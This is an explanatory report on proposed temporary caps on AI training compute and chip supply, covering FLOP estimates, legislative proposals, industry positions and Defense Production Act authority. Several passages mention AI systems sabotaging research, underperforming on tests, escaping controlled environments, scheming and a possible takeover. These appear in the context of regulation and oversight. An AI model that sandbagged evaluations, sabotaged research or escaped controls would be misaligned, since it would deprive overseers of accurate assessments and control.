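# Temporary caps on AI training compute and chip supply

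## What would a temporary cap limit, and why consider one?

A temporary cap on AI compute is a time-limited legal maximum on the computing power that companies may use to train AI models, or on the supply of the chips that provide it. It is meant to slow the development of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems of their day, while safety research and regulation catch up. By early December 2026 no government had publicly imposed a general cap of this kind. But several governments attach legal duties to models above a given amount of compute, and the United States restricts the export of advanced chips, so some of what a cap would need already exists.

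### Compute, training and inference

"Compute" refers both to computing work and to the chips that do it. Work is usually measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single arithmetic steps such as one multiplication. The total work in a job is counted in FLOP, and a chip's speed is measured in FLOP per second. A law-journal article, *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, likens the total to the distance a car travels, which makes FLOP per second the car's speed. The totals are so large that people write them as powers of ten, such as 10^26, which is a 1 followed by 26 zeros.

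An AI model consists largely of numbers called parameters, and training adjusts them on data to reduce the model's errors. Developers begin with pre-training on a very large body of general data. They then refine the model with methods that use less compute, such as fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller, specialised dataset. Inference means running the finished model, for instance to answer a question. One answer needs far less compute than a training run, but a service with hundreds of millions of users can use more compute in total on inference than on training. Both training and inference run on AI chips, which are specialised processors such as Nvidia's data-centre GPUs (graphics processing units). Analysts often express a mixed stock of chips as an equivalent number of Nvidia H100 GPUs.

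Suppose that a company sets 100,000 chips to work on one training run for 90 days. Each chip has a peak speed of 10^15 FLOP per second, roughly that of an H100. Chips spend part of their time waiting for data and for one another, so assume that they achieve 40 percent of the peak. Ninety days is about 7.8 million seconds, and the total is therefore:

100,000 chips × 10^15 FLOP per second × 0.4 × 7.8 million seconds ≈ 3 × 10^26 FLOP

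Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks computing trends, estimates that the largest known training run, for the model Grok 4, used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. Companies disclose little about their newest models, so larger runs may well exist.

Utilisation is the only number in the example that an outsider cannot learn from a delivery note. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, assume only 15 to 35 percent for pre-training on the H800, a variant of the H100 with slower connections between chips. At 20 percent, the 90-day run in the example would take 180 days. At their assumed rental price of $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour, the 90-day run would cost roughly $320 million to $650 million.

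### Where a cap can bite

The narrowest option is a law that prohibits any **single training run** above a set number of FLOP. With a limit of 10^26 FLOP, the company in the example would have to stop after 29 days. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares four proposals with this type of prohibition, and their limits range a thousandfold, from 10^24 to 10^27 FLOP.

A per-run limit leaves most of a developer's research untouched. Denain and Wu estimate that final training runs took about 10 percent of OpenAI's spending on research compute in 2024, and about 12 and 23 percent at two smaller Chinese companies, Z.ai and MiniMax. The rest went to experiments, generating artificial training data, and models the companies never released. These are shares of spending, and the shares of FLOP may differ because experiments tend to use chips less efficiently. A company under a per-run cap could continue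 all of that work and look for ways to get more out of the runs it is still allowed. The law would also need to define what counts as part of a run. Many estimates count only the final pre-training run, yet *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* cites later enhancements that improve a model as much as a fivefold increase in training compute would, and in some cases as much as a more than twentyfold increase would.

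A limit on **a company's research compute** would cover the experiments too. *How to pace the US frontier*, by the nonprofit AI Futures Project, suggests that companies might have to devote at least 70 percent of their compute to outside customers and 25 percent to published safety research, which would leave at most 5 percent for making models more capable. That would be a drastic change, since OpenAI split its compute about evenly between research and inference in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026).

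However, a cap set as a percentage of a company's chips rises as the company adds chips. Epoch AI also estimates that OpenAI's total compute quadrupled in both 2024 and 2025. If a company's stock of chips grows at that rate, 5 percent of it after one year equals 20 percent of what the company had when the rule began. To hold research compute level, a share-based rule would have to tighten every year or be combined with an absolute ceiling. Someone would also have to judge what each chip is doing. The AI Futures Project would place auditors inside the companies and forbid the companies to buy AI-generated data from outsiders, since a friendly customer could otherwise produce training data on "inference" chips and sell it back.

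Governments could instead limit **data-centre capacity**, in megawatts or in numbers of installed chips. Buildings and power lines are hard to hide, and an inspector would not need to know what software is running, but this kind of cap would be less precise. A cap in gigawatts would still let compute rise as operators replaced old chips, because newer chips do more work per watt. OpenAI's data-centre power tripled each year, from 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 to 1.9 gigawatts two years later, and its computing power grew faster still for this reason. The cap would also restrict many firms that do not develop frontier models. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that the five best-resourced frontier developers probably accounted for less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. Much of the rest served cloud customers, recommendation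 systems for social media and advertising, and smaller model developers.

A cap on **chip production or sales** is the least direct limit on training, because it slows growth in the supply of chips without restricting the use of existing ones. By the end of 2025, manufacturers had sold AI chips equivalent to about 20 million H100s. The 100,000 chips in the example are half a percent of that stock, so even a complete halt in sales would not prevent a run of that size. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15 to 20 percent of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025, so they could keep expanding for some time by outbidding other users for existing chips.

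Production limits also take effect slowly. Epoch AI estimates that factories make a chip's logic circuits about 16 weeks before the chip ships, and installation may take another three months. A limit on factory output would therefore reach data centres after roughly six months. Its effect would then build up, because it would hold back growth in the world's stock of AI compute, which tripled in 2025 alone. For a cap of a few months, limits on training runs or research compute look like the only ones that would take effect in time.

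### Thresholds, export controls and bans

*How to Catch a GPU* separates "strict" thresholds, above which an activity is illegal, from "regulated" ones, above which it needs a licence or monitoring. Only strict thresholds are caps, but the two are easy to confuse because they use the same units. Every compute threshold in American state law is of the regulated kind. California SB 53 (2025), in AGORA's database of AI laws, defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, including later fine-tuning. Developers of these models must publish transparency reports and notify the state of serious safety incidents, but they may train models of any size. New York and Illinois use the same figure, according to Mondaq's *Illinois Imposes Transparency And Safety Obligations On Frontier AI Systems*.

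Export controls restrict who may buy chips, but they don't necessarily reduce the total supply. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) reports that China was a major buyer of high-bandwidth memory, a component that feeds data to AI chips, in 2024, until new American controls cut off Chinese developers' access. Factories kept making the memory, and demand from four American chip designers was rising steeply. By the second half of 2025, those four were taking nearly all of the world's supply.

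A temporary cap has a planned end, unlike a permanent ban. It either expires on a sunset date unless lawmakers renew it, or ends when a release condition is met, such as a finding that a safety test has become reliable. A moratorium is the strictest form of temporary cap, allowing no new activity.

### Why compute is the lever

Developers also need data, algorithms and skilled researchers, and a government could in principle restrict any of these, but chips are more practical to regulate. *Computing Power and the Governance of AI* points out that chips are physical objects, so a supplier can withhold them from a particular user, whereas data and algorithms are much harder to keep from anyone. Training an advanced model takes tens of thousands of chips, which a company cannot acquire or run inconspicuously. Chips can also be counted. A developer can estimate the FLOP in a training run before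 starting it, and an auditor can check the figure afterwards. Because frontier training is so expensive, a high limit would not affect universities and small companies.

The supply chain for advanced AI chips depends on unusually few companies. TSMC, a Taiwanese manufacturer, has about 90 percent of the world's capacity for making the most advanced logic circuits, and it also packages them with memory. Three companies, SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, make the high-bandwidth memory. ASML, a Dutch firm, has 100 percent of the market for the machines that print the finest circuits with extreme ultraviolet light, according to *ASML May Benefit More From the AI Memory War Than TSMC* (Castellano, 2026).

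Only some of these chokepoints would suit a cap on AI chips. Epoch AI calculates that Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon used over 90 percent of advanced packaging and of high-bandwidth memory (measured by value) in 2025, but only about 12 percent of advanced logic circuits. Most of the logic goes into phones, personal computers and other products. A limit on packaging or memory would therefore fall almost entirely on AI, while a limit on logic production would mostly affect consumer electronics.

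Another reason to intervene at training is that finished models are harder to monitor. Barnett (2026) notes in *The Closing Window* that a frontier model may need 10,000 or 100,000 GPUs to train but can run on only a few. Its parameters are also easy to copy; those of the best openly available models take up about one terabyte, which fits on an ordinary hard drive. Before training, a government has to watch only a small number of very large sites, but afterwards it may have to watch every small cluster that could run a copy. Barnett knows of no way to prove that a developer has deleted every copy.

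### What the time is for

A cap gives people time but does not itself make any model safer, so the argument for it depends on how they use that time. In the summary of Axios' *First look* (2026), the AI Futures Project wants development slow enough that "the world is ready" when superintelligence arrives. The project treats a complete pause in training only as a stopgap until longer-lasting rules are in place.

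A cap on capability work frees chips for other uses. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) includes a version of the pause in which those chips go to safety research instead of to customers. A cap could also allow more time for testing, which matters because some abilities seem to appear abruptly as models grow. Early versions of GPT-3, a 2020 OpenAI model, scored near zero on arithmetic, and performance then jumped at around 2 × 10^22 FLOP of training compute. Critics reply that such jumps partly reflect all-or-nothing scoring. But a tester checking whether a model can complete a dangerous task will see the same sudden change, and may need months with each new model to find it.

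Law-making is even slower. The European Union adopted its AI Act in June 2024, but its rules for general-purpose models were due to become enforceable only in August 2026, according to Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*. Epoch AI finds that the training compute of frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. At that rate, training compute would grow about thirtyfold between the Act's adoption and the enforcement of these rules.

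A slowdown could also postpone benefits, including faster economic growth and new cures, according to the think tank IFP. IFP would slow only the kinds of automated AI research that cross a defined risk threshold. The AI Futures Project has a reservation about timing. A constant limit on research compute yields most of its extra months early, while models are still relatively weak. Extra months would be worth more later, when the danger is greater and more capable models could help with the safety work.

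### Compute as a proxy for danger

The main doubt about any such cap is that FLOP measure effort rather than the harm governments worry about. The EU's experience shows how loose the connection between the two can become. Under the European Commission's text of *Article 51* of the AI Act, a model is presumed to have "high impact capabilities" once its training exceeds 10^25 FLOP, and its developer takes on additional duties. The company in the example above would pass that threshold in under three days. The European Commission's *Recital 111*, part of the Act's preamble, calls for adjusting the threshold over time and supplementing it with direct measures of capability. In April 2026 Bertuzzi reported that tens of models would soon exceed the threshold, and that the Commission had not committed to updating it.

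A compute cap can also miss capable or dangerous models that need little compute to train. AlphaFold 2, which predicts protein structures at a superhuman level, took fewer than 10^23 operations to train, about a hundredth of the compute used for GPT-4. When researchers set MegaSyn, a small drug-discovery model, to look for poisons, it proposed tens of thousands of toxic molecules in under six hours. No plausible cap on frontier training would restrict either model. Better algorithms also reduce the compute needed for a given capability, so a fixed cap would allow more capable models over time.

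These errors matter more for a cap than for a reporting rule. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* recommends using a threshold as a filter that triggers closer scrutiny. If the filter catches a harmless model, the developer loses some time on paperwork and tests. A cap has no second stage, so the harmless model does not get built. Heim and colleagues partly answer this concern by arguing that, as long as larger runs keep producing better models, the most capable systems will come from the few companies with the most chips, whatever happens to the cost of older capabilities. Compute is therefore a reasonable guide to who is at the frontier in a given year, even though it poorly predicts which models are dangerous in absolute terms. That favours a short cap on the largest developers over a fixed limit that lasts many years.

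## Which caps have been proposed, and who supports or opposes them?

In March 2023, the open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* brought the idea of a temporary limit on frontier training to a wide public. More than 1,000 executives and researchers signed it, including Elon Musk, Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and the AI scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. They asked every AI laboratory to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months, and called on governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not agree quickly. The laboratories did not pause, and governments did not impose a moratorium. Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent from Vermont, later quoted the letter in the opening findings of the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026).

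The signatories measured power by comparison with a named model, so a company cannot clearly tell in advance whether a planned training run is allowed. A treaty draft from the same year instead proposed a global cap on training compute, and several later plans for international agreements also use training compute as the measure.

By late 2025, tens of thousands of people had signed a statement calling for a prohibition on superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans at all cognitive tasks. They wanted the prohibition to last until scientists broadly agree that development will be safe and the public strongly supports it, rather than for the six months proposed earlier.

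In July 2026, more than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the U.S. government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to "deliberately pace" automated AI development, in which AI systems do much of the research themselves. They did not propose a limit. The AI Futures Project wrote its plan for domestic rules the week after the letter appeared.

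### Limits on a single training run

The four proposals mentioned earlier for a limit on single training runs all date from 2025. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) has the lowest limit. The other three proposals come from Al Ramiah and colleagues, Andrea Miotti (of the campaign group ControlAI) and colleagues, and Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, the nonprofit that published the 2023 letter. The table gives each limit and how long the company in the earlier example, with its 100,000 chips, would take to reach it. The last column lists some of the controls that *How to Catch a GPU* finds in each plan for runs below the limit.

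| Proposal | Prohibited above | Time to reach the limit | Controls on permitted training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10^24 FLOP | 7 hours | Approval and monitoring above 10^22 FLOP |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10^25 FLOP | 3 days | Inspectors and cameras on site; identity checks on customers who rent compute |
| Miotti and colleagues | 10^27 FLOP | 9½ months | Licences for developers; approval before training |
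| Aguirre | 10^27 FLOP | 9½ months | Licences; approval before training; cryptographic proof of what a developer trained |

The lowest limit, 10^24 FLOP, is less than some existing models took to train. Scher and colleagues estimate that DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model whose parameters anyone can download, took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B about 5 × 10^24. People could go on using both, but nobody could train another model on that scale. The highest limit in the table, 10^27, is twice the estimate for Grok 4, the largest known run. But Grok 4 came out in July 2025, and if the biggest runs have kept growing fivefold a year, one of them would have reached 10^27 about five months later. Even the highest limit may therefore already be below the largest current runs.

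The choice between the proposed caps depends mainly on how much training one thinks is dangerous, and Scher and colleagues say that nobody knows. They argue that negotiators should start with a low limit and adjust it, because a limit set too high could be catastrophic. But many more organisations would be able to break a low limit, which raises the cost of enforcement. According to *How to Catch a GPU*, the search for hidden chips is the first part of enforcement to fail as the limit falls, because small sites look like ordinary buildings.

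### The Scher agreement

Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that has long warned of extinction from AI, propose a global cap enforced by a coalition led by the United States and China. The two countries would form the coalition's Executive Council, which could later admit other states with leverage over AI development. Keeping the council small would let it change the rules quickly. A technical body would coordinate the restrictions and verification, but the two governments could also verify compliance themselves, because neither would have much reason to trust the other.

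Enforcement would begin with the chips. Intelligence and police agencies would search for existing chips using sales records, electricity consumption, inspections and whistleblowers. The coalition would track new chips from the factory onwards. Any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s (which cost about $500,000 in total in 2025) would have to be kept in a monitored facility.

Under this hardware limit, an unmonitored cluster of sixteen H100s running at 40 percent of peak speed would take about 18 days to reach 10^22 FLOP and five years to reach 10^24. Its owner could therefore evade the approval rule within weeks, but could not plausibly break the outright ban without combining several clusters. It seems sensible to make the ban harder to evade, since it matters most.

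Inspectors inside the monitored facilities would first need to determine whether chips were running existing models or training new ones. They would have continuous physical access at the start. Later, tamper-resistant mechanisms on the chips might take over some of the inspectors' work, which would allow more kinds of use with fewer visits.

The agreement would also restrict research, because better algorithms would otherwise make the 10^24 FLOP limit less effective. The coalition would prohibit work that advances towards superintelligence or makes cheating easier to hide, and would check compliance partly by interviewing researchers. This is probably the hardest provision to accept, because it would restrict which questions scientists may study, whereas a chip limit affects a modest number of companies and data-centre operators. The line between permitted and prohibited research is also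 much less clear than a FLOP threshold.

Countries outside the coalition would face export controls on chips and chipmaking equipment, then sanctions and visa bans, and if necessary, action to disrupt a project aimed at superintelligence. The halt is temporary only in that it would end once a set condition is met, and Scher and colleagues expect that it could last for decades. They concede that it would sacrifice useful AI, give up the American lead, risk exposing secrets to inspectors, and impose costs on industry and financial markets. They also concede that the political will for it does not exist, and describe a version that would start from today's conditions and build up to the full agreement in stages.

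### The data-centre moratorium

Sanders has introduced two bills that would restrict AI development directly. The first, S. 4214 from March 2026, would ban building or upgrading AI data centres in the United States, including projects already under way, until Congress had passed laws on a list of subjects and expressly ended the moratorium. The definition covers any site that companies use to develop or run AI models at scale. It also covers sites of more than 20 megawatts that either have liquid cooling or can deliver at least 20 kilowatts to a single server rack. Twenty megawatts would power very roughly 20,000 H100s.

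This cap applies to new capacity and does not limit training. An owner could keep using every installed chip, and could move chips from serving customers to training a larger model. Depending on how courts read "upgrading", the ban on upgrades could stop operators from gaining compute by swapping in newer chips, which a limit in megawatts alone would allow.

Its export clause would also require the Commerce Department to block sales of chips, computers and networking equipment for AI data centres, or for training or deploying AI at scale, to any country without laws comparable to those on the list. The United States does not yet have such laws, and few countries, if any, would qualify at first. American suppliers would therefore lose most of the foreign market for new AI data centres at the same time as the domestic one.

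The moratorium has purposes besides safety. To end it, Congress would have to provide for federal review of AI products before release, sharing the gains with workers, preventing job losses, protecting household electricity bills and the climate, giving communities a veto over construction, and creating union jobs. In *Bernie Sanders and AOC introduce bill to pause building of new datacenters*, Noor describes the moratorium as a way to allow time for federal safeguards, and quotes Sanders's fear that Congress is "totally unprepared" for the changes under way. This broad list may attract allies who care little about superintelligence, but it also makes the moratorium hard to end, because disagreement over any item could hold up the rest.

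The Senate referred the bill to its Commerce Committee the day Sanders introduced it. Congress Docket, an unofficial bill tracker, listed no further action as of June 2026 (*Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act*, 2026).

Resistance to data centres has had more success in local politics. Landes reports in *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban* that communities voted on roughly 45 data-centre ballot measures in the November 2026 midterms and passed about 33 restrictive ones. The main concerns were electricity bills, noise and strain on infrastructure. Landes warns against reading the results as support for limits on frontier models.

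### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

The second bill contains the closest thing in Congress to the cap this report describes. Sanders introduced it in the Senate in September 2026 as S. 5493, and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, introduced the House version, H.R. 10538, a day later. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a one-page summary by Sanders and Casar, lists a permanent ban on superintelligence, a pause in advanced AI development, and a new cabinet-level agency to supervise both.

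The pause in the House bill works as a compute cap because the bill generally defines an advanced system by the amount of compute used to train it. The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban* puts the threshold at 10^25 operations or more, a figure that the head of the new department would adjust every year. Until the department was fully staffed and had issued safety rules, companies could not train, modify or fine-tune these systems, or deploy any they had not yet released.

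The figure matches both the limit proposed by Al Ramiah and colleagues and the European Union's threshold for extra duties, but an American developer that reached it under this bill would have to stop. The bill's restriction on modifying models is also broader than a cap on new training runs. As The Standard describes it, a company might not be allowed to retrain a released model even to correct a fault.

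The bill would also ban any system with a "superintelligence precursor characteristic", meaning a trait that could lead to superintelligence, and this ban could outlast the pause. The bill lists six such traits. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) quotes the first, the capacity to automate AI research or greatly accelerate it. Others include helping to design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, deceiving humans, and modifying the system's own functions, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026).

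Reason, a libertarian magazine, objects that this would outlaw AI already in use. It cites the sponsors' press release, where they said that today's models can automate research to build smarter AI and can hack into computers, both of which are listed precursor traits. The objection looks strong, because if current models have even one such trait, companies could train large models after the pause but could not possess the ones they already have. The sponsors may expect developers to remove these abilities, since their summary has the agency supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities. However, nobody has shown that a developer can remove a model's ability to speed up AI research while keeping the model useful for ordinary programming.

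Casar has since suggested a smaller measure. In November the evaluation nonprofit METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had from March 2024 to October 2025, and attributed most of the acceleration to the use of AI in research. A day later Casar called for a ban on recursive self-improvement, in which AI repeatedly designs and builds better AI. Casar then told an interviewer that a "skinny bill" on this should be a priority for the new Congress and might win Republican votes. The bill would restrict a use of AI rather than an amount of compute. Reason found that the existing bill uses the term "recursive self-improvement" once and doesn't define it, so it offers little help with drafting the new one.

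Both versions of the superintelligence bill were still in committee in November 2026, the Senate's in Commerce and the House's in Oversight and Government Reform. All unfinished bills lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027, so the sponsors will have to reintroduce them. In September, the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) described the bill as unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress. Democrats then won both chambers in the midterms, as Landes reports, and Representative Yassamin Ansari of Arizona, an original House sponsor, wants a development pause at the top of the party's agenda "on day 1". President Trump could still veto such a pause. A bill to ban superintelligent AI is also before British legislators, according to Perrigo's *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (2026).

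### Slowing automated research

The other main proposals of 2026 concern the moment when AI systems take over AI research, which could make progress much too fast for any legislature to follow. The AI Futures Project offers four options, to be adopted roughly in order of difficulty, and only two of them limit compute.

The simplest proposed cap is a complete pause on improving frontier models. The government could enforce it by requiring companies to use their compute only to run models for outside customers or leave it idle, which would cap research compute at zero. Companies would still prepare for the end of the pause, for example by generating training data before it begins, and their engineers could keep making existing models cheaper to run. The second option is the rule described earlier, which sets minimum shares of compute for customers and for published safety work, and so caps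 the compute left for everything else.

Instead of setting those minimum shares, the government could restrict which models companies may use for AI research. The project's tentative rule would let companies train models of any size, but use a model for research only if it finished training at least nine months earlier. The public would normally get a model before its developer could use it for research, and models capable of sabotaging that research would have to wait longer for the opportunity. People who doubt that AI will speed up its own development should also find the rule easy to accept, because on their view it would change little.

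The project's preferred long-term scheme would require each company to keep its estimated risk of causing an irreversible AI takeover below a set figure, for example 1 percent a month. Independent assessors with the same access as employees would make the estimates. The example figure comes from an illustration in which an unrestricted transition to AI that outperforms top experts would take 18 months and carry a 75 percent chance of takeover, and regulation could reduce that chance to about 40 percent while keeping the United States ahead of China. With three leading companies, that works out at roughly 1 percent a month for each. The project acknowledges that this is enormously high, and compares it with the aviation standard of one catastrophic failure in a billion flight-hours.

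Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for a slowdown in September 2026 and outlined legislation in a November essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. His plan includes a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model may help build the next one. The wait resembles the nine-month rule, which also does not restrict compute, but lasts at most a third as long. Amodei would also require risk assessments and outside testing, place evaluators inside the laboratories, and let the government block risky training. The power to block training could work as a prohibition in individual cases, but it would not give companies a fixed number to plan around. Amodei opposes a general pause.

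Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI favour a limit that would evolve over time and apply to a model's capability, not its training compute. A capability limit targets the danger more directly than a compute cap does, but someone has to measure capability, and a developer may not know what a model can do until after training it. The AI Futures Project also sees a risk that companies would make their models underperform on the tests, although it expects auditors to be able to catch this.

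The companies' leaders have thus moved towards some form of slowdown while avoiding the kind of cap that would bind them soonest.

### The administration, Senator Hawley and China

Trump opposes caps mainly because of competition with China. Roll Call reports that at the United Nations in September 2026, he rejected what he called a "globalist scheme to control" AI and said that whoever wins superintelligence wins. He also said that the United States leads China "by a lot". On that view, a cap would give away an advantage. But a long lead could also support a cap, since a country that is far ahead can slow down with less risk of being overtaken. This is one of the AI Futures Project's arguments for acting alone.

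The administration's formal policy also makes a cap unlikely. The Standard reports that Executive Order 14409 rejects what it calls overly burdensome regulation and rules out mandatory licensing before new models are released, though it includes national security measures. A ban on training would restrict developers more than the licensing that the order rules out. In June, Trump signed an order creating a voluntary process for developers to share models with the government before release, according to ExecutiveGov's *Sanders, Casar Propose Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*.

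In early September, senior officials Howard Lutnick and Michael Kratsios co-hosted G20 talks on principles that advise governments against creating new regulators specifically for AI. Forkast quotes Kratsios as reasoning that policymakers need not treat every new technology as a "first-of-a-kind" problem. Existing regulators would apply their rules to AI in their own sectors. This works better for medical devices or lending than for frontier training, which has no sector regulator.

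Republicans in Congress are less uniform in their views. Senator Josh Hawley of Missouri introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, which would set up a Department of Energy testing programme for systems trained with more than 10^26 operations. The bill cites significant opportunities from AI as well as risks to national security, public safety, civil liberties and jobs. According to Congress Docket's summary, its definitions cover "scheming behavior" by AI systems and loss of control over them. Hawley therefore shares many of the concerns behind a cap, but his bill would base regulation on test results, and 10^26 operations is the threshold for testing rather than a maximum. The Senate referred the bill to the Commerce Committee in September 2025. In September 2026, a bipartisan group of ten House members also asked their leaders to speed up work on AI oversight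 bills, citing incidents in which AI agents had escaped from controlled environments.

China has not publicly proposed or accepted a cap on training compute. It and the other 19 members of the G20 endorsed the September principles. In its 2023 Global AI Governance Initiative, China called for international cooperation on AI risks and objected to barriers that keep other countries from developing AI. That objection is clearly aimed at American chip controls, which also suggest why the design of a cap would matter to Beijing. An agreement that froze each country at its present level would preserve the American lead, while a single limit for everyone, set well below the frontier as in the Scher proposal, would remove much of it.

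Several American politicians and advocates want the United States and China to reach an agreement on AI. During President Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington in September, Sanders urged Trump to work with Xi on limits, including a ban on superintelligence. Representative Ro Khanna of California, the senior Democrat on the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party, asked only for an agreement on "basic inspections and safety standards". Brendan Steinhauser, who heads the advocacy group Alliance for Secure AI, has called for an enforceable deal between the two countries. He praised Sanders and Casar for taking superintelligence seriously but wanted "a more measured approach" than their bill.

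### The companies and the charge of regulatory capture

Most of the companies' leaders support slowing down if others do too. *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, a press release from Sen. Bernie Sanders' office, collects their statements. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said in January 2026 that he would support a pause if he knew other companies and countries were pausing too. In February, Amodei said he was "absolutely in favor of trying" to slow down if other countries did. Musk, who leads xAI, had said in December that he would "certainly slow down AI and robotics" if he could. Altman, Hassabis and Musk all backed Amodei's call for a slowdown in September.

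A condition of this kind is reasonable for a company that would lose customers by stopping alone, but it is a weaker argument against a law. A national cap would bind all American developers at once, leaving only foreign competitors outside it. Industry critics have therefore focused on those competitors. Casar told Roll Call that some people in the technology industry oppose a mandatory pause at home without an international agreement. He responded that no other industry gets to set its safety rules by its own tolerance for risk.

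Some employees go further than their employers. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, endorsed the superintelligence bill because the technology "could either go extremely right or extremely wrong". Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind speaking personally, said the current path would most likely lead to an existential catastrophe.

David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, explains the executives' change of position less charitably. Axios reported in December that he called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", meaning that established firms would use the rules to keep out competitors. The charge has some merit against that plan. Risk assessments, outside tests and resident evaluators cost money whatever a developer's size, and a company with billions in revenue can pay for them more easily than a new one can. A company that already leads might also be able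 to tolerate waiting 60 to 90 days before using a new model for research.

The objection that restrictions favour some companies over others applies less to a compute cap. A maximum on the size of a training run binds the largest developers first and gives smaller ones time to catch up, at least up to the limit. The AI Futures Project also argues that a rule based on compute would apply equally to all frontier companies, making it difficult for a government to favour one. A company could still bribe officials to overlook a violation, but others could detect that more easily than a biased judgement about risk. The project acknowledges that its own preferred scheme is more vulnerable to company influence, because companies will press the assessors to find their models safe. A freeze on data-centre construction is harder to defend against the objection, because companies that already own large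 sites would keep them while newcomers could not build their own.

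## Do governments have the legal power to impose a cap?

No American statute mentions limits on training runs or research compute. The AI Futures Project nevertheless thinks the U.S. government could require companies to slow down today, with little setup time. At least one old statute might be broad enough to allow this, so a reader who commented on the project's plan that "there is no law that lets anyone do this" put it too strongly. But a cap would be much more likely to survive a court challenge if Congress passed a new law authorizing it.

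A US president who wants to cap AI training must find a statute that allows it, because declaring an emergency is not enough. In 1952, during the Korean War, President Truman seized the country's steel mills to prevent a strike. The Supreme Court ruled in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube v. Sawyer* that he needed authority from Congress or the Constitution and had it from neither.

### The Defense Production Act

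The most promising legal basis for a cap is the Defense Production Act of 1950, which lets the president direct private industry for national defence. Title I (50 U.S.C. § 4511) gives the president two main powers. The priorities power, which agencies use routinely, puts the government's orders ahead of a company's other orders. The broader allocation power lets the president "allocate materials, services, and facilities" in whatever way and on whatever conditions he thinks national defence requires.

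Rozenshtein (2026) notes in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic* that the US government used the Act's allocation power to ration aluminium and copper during the Korean War and to redirect medical supplies during the coronavirus pandemic. It has otherwise barely used this power, so courts have rarely had to decide how far it extends.

The wording suits a compute cap rather well, since chips are materials, data centres are facilities, and rented computing is a service. Under the Commerce Department's regulations (15 C.F.R. Part 700), an allocation order can require a company to stop or reduce production, forbid it to use certain materials or facilities, or set the maximum quantity it may use for a specific purpose. Such a maximum is close to a quota on training compute.

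The same reader objected that Congress wrote the Act to make factories produce more, so using it to make data centres do less would be a "novel inversion". A partial precedent is the War Production Board's closure of most of the country's gold mines in 1942, under an earlier statute with almost the same allocation wording. However, the board wanted to free miners and equipment for copper and other war metals, whereas a training cap is meant to prevent a kind of work and would not redirect chips to defence uses. The government would have to argue that preventing a dangerous technology itself promotes national defence.

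The US government has some room to argue that a cap serves national defence under the Defense Production Act. The Act's definition of national defence includes protecting critical infrastructure, which capable AI models could attack. In *The Defense Production Act*, an essay for the libertarian Cato Institute, Grabow (2026) complains that administrations of both parties have relied on an "ever-expanding definition of national defense" to subsidise favoured industries. But stretching the definition is easier for subsidies than for a cap, because companies that receive subsidies do not sue.

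The required findings are another obstacle. Under § 4511(b), the president may control the general distribution of a material in the civilian market only after finding that it is scarce, critical and essential to national defence. He must also find that defence needs cannot otherwise be met without a significant dislocation of the civilian market that causes appreciable hardship. AI chips might pass the first test but would probably fail the second, because the Pentagon could get the chips it needs by having its own orders filled first.

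The government could reply that it does not need such findings to limit how a few companies use chips they already own, because such a limit does not control "general distribution". This argument would be stronger for a limit on training runs or research compute than for a cap on chip sales, which plainly controls distribution.

An agency can issue regulations faster under the Defense Production Act because § 4559 exempts them from the usual rulemaking procedure. The section normally requires only 30 days for public comment, and officials can waive even that for a temporary rule in urgent circumstances. Under the usual procedure, by one estimate, an agency would need 12 to 24 months to write a rule and answer public comments.

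### Whether the Act is still in force

The allocation power expires unless Congress renews it. The Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026) explains that the Act has always had a sunset clause and that Congress had most recently moved the expiry date to 30 September 2026. Section 2004 of a stopgap funding law then moved it to 11 December 2026 (Congressional Record, 2026). The Senate passed that law by 90 votes to 6 and the House by 370 to 48, according to GovConWire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts*.

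In early December the Act was therefore still in force, but due to expire within days. CBS News' *Congress returns with short timeline to avoid government shutdown* described another stopgap as apparently inevitable, and that stopgap could extend the Act again, as the September law did. The House has also voted to renew the Act through 2031 as part of its annual defence bill, which passed by 216 votes to 212 in July, according to Defense Daily's *House Narrowly Votes To Pass $1.15 Trillion FY ‘27 NDAA*.

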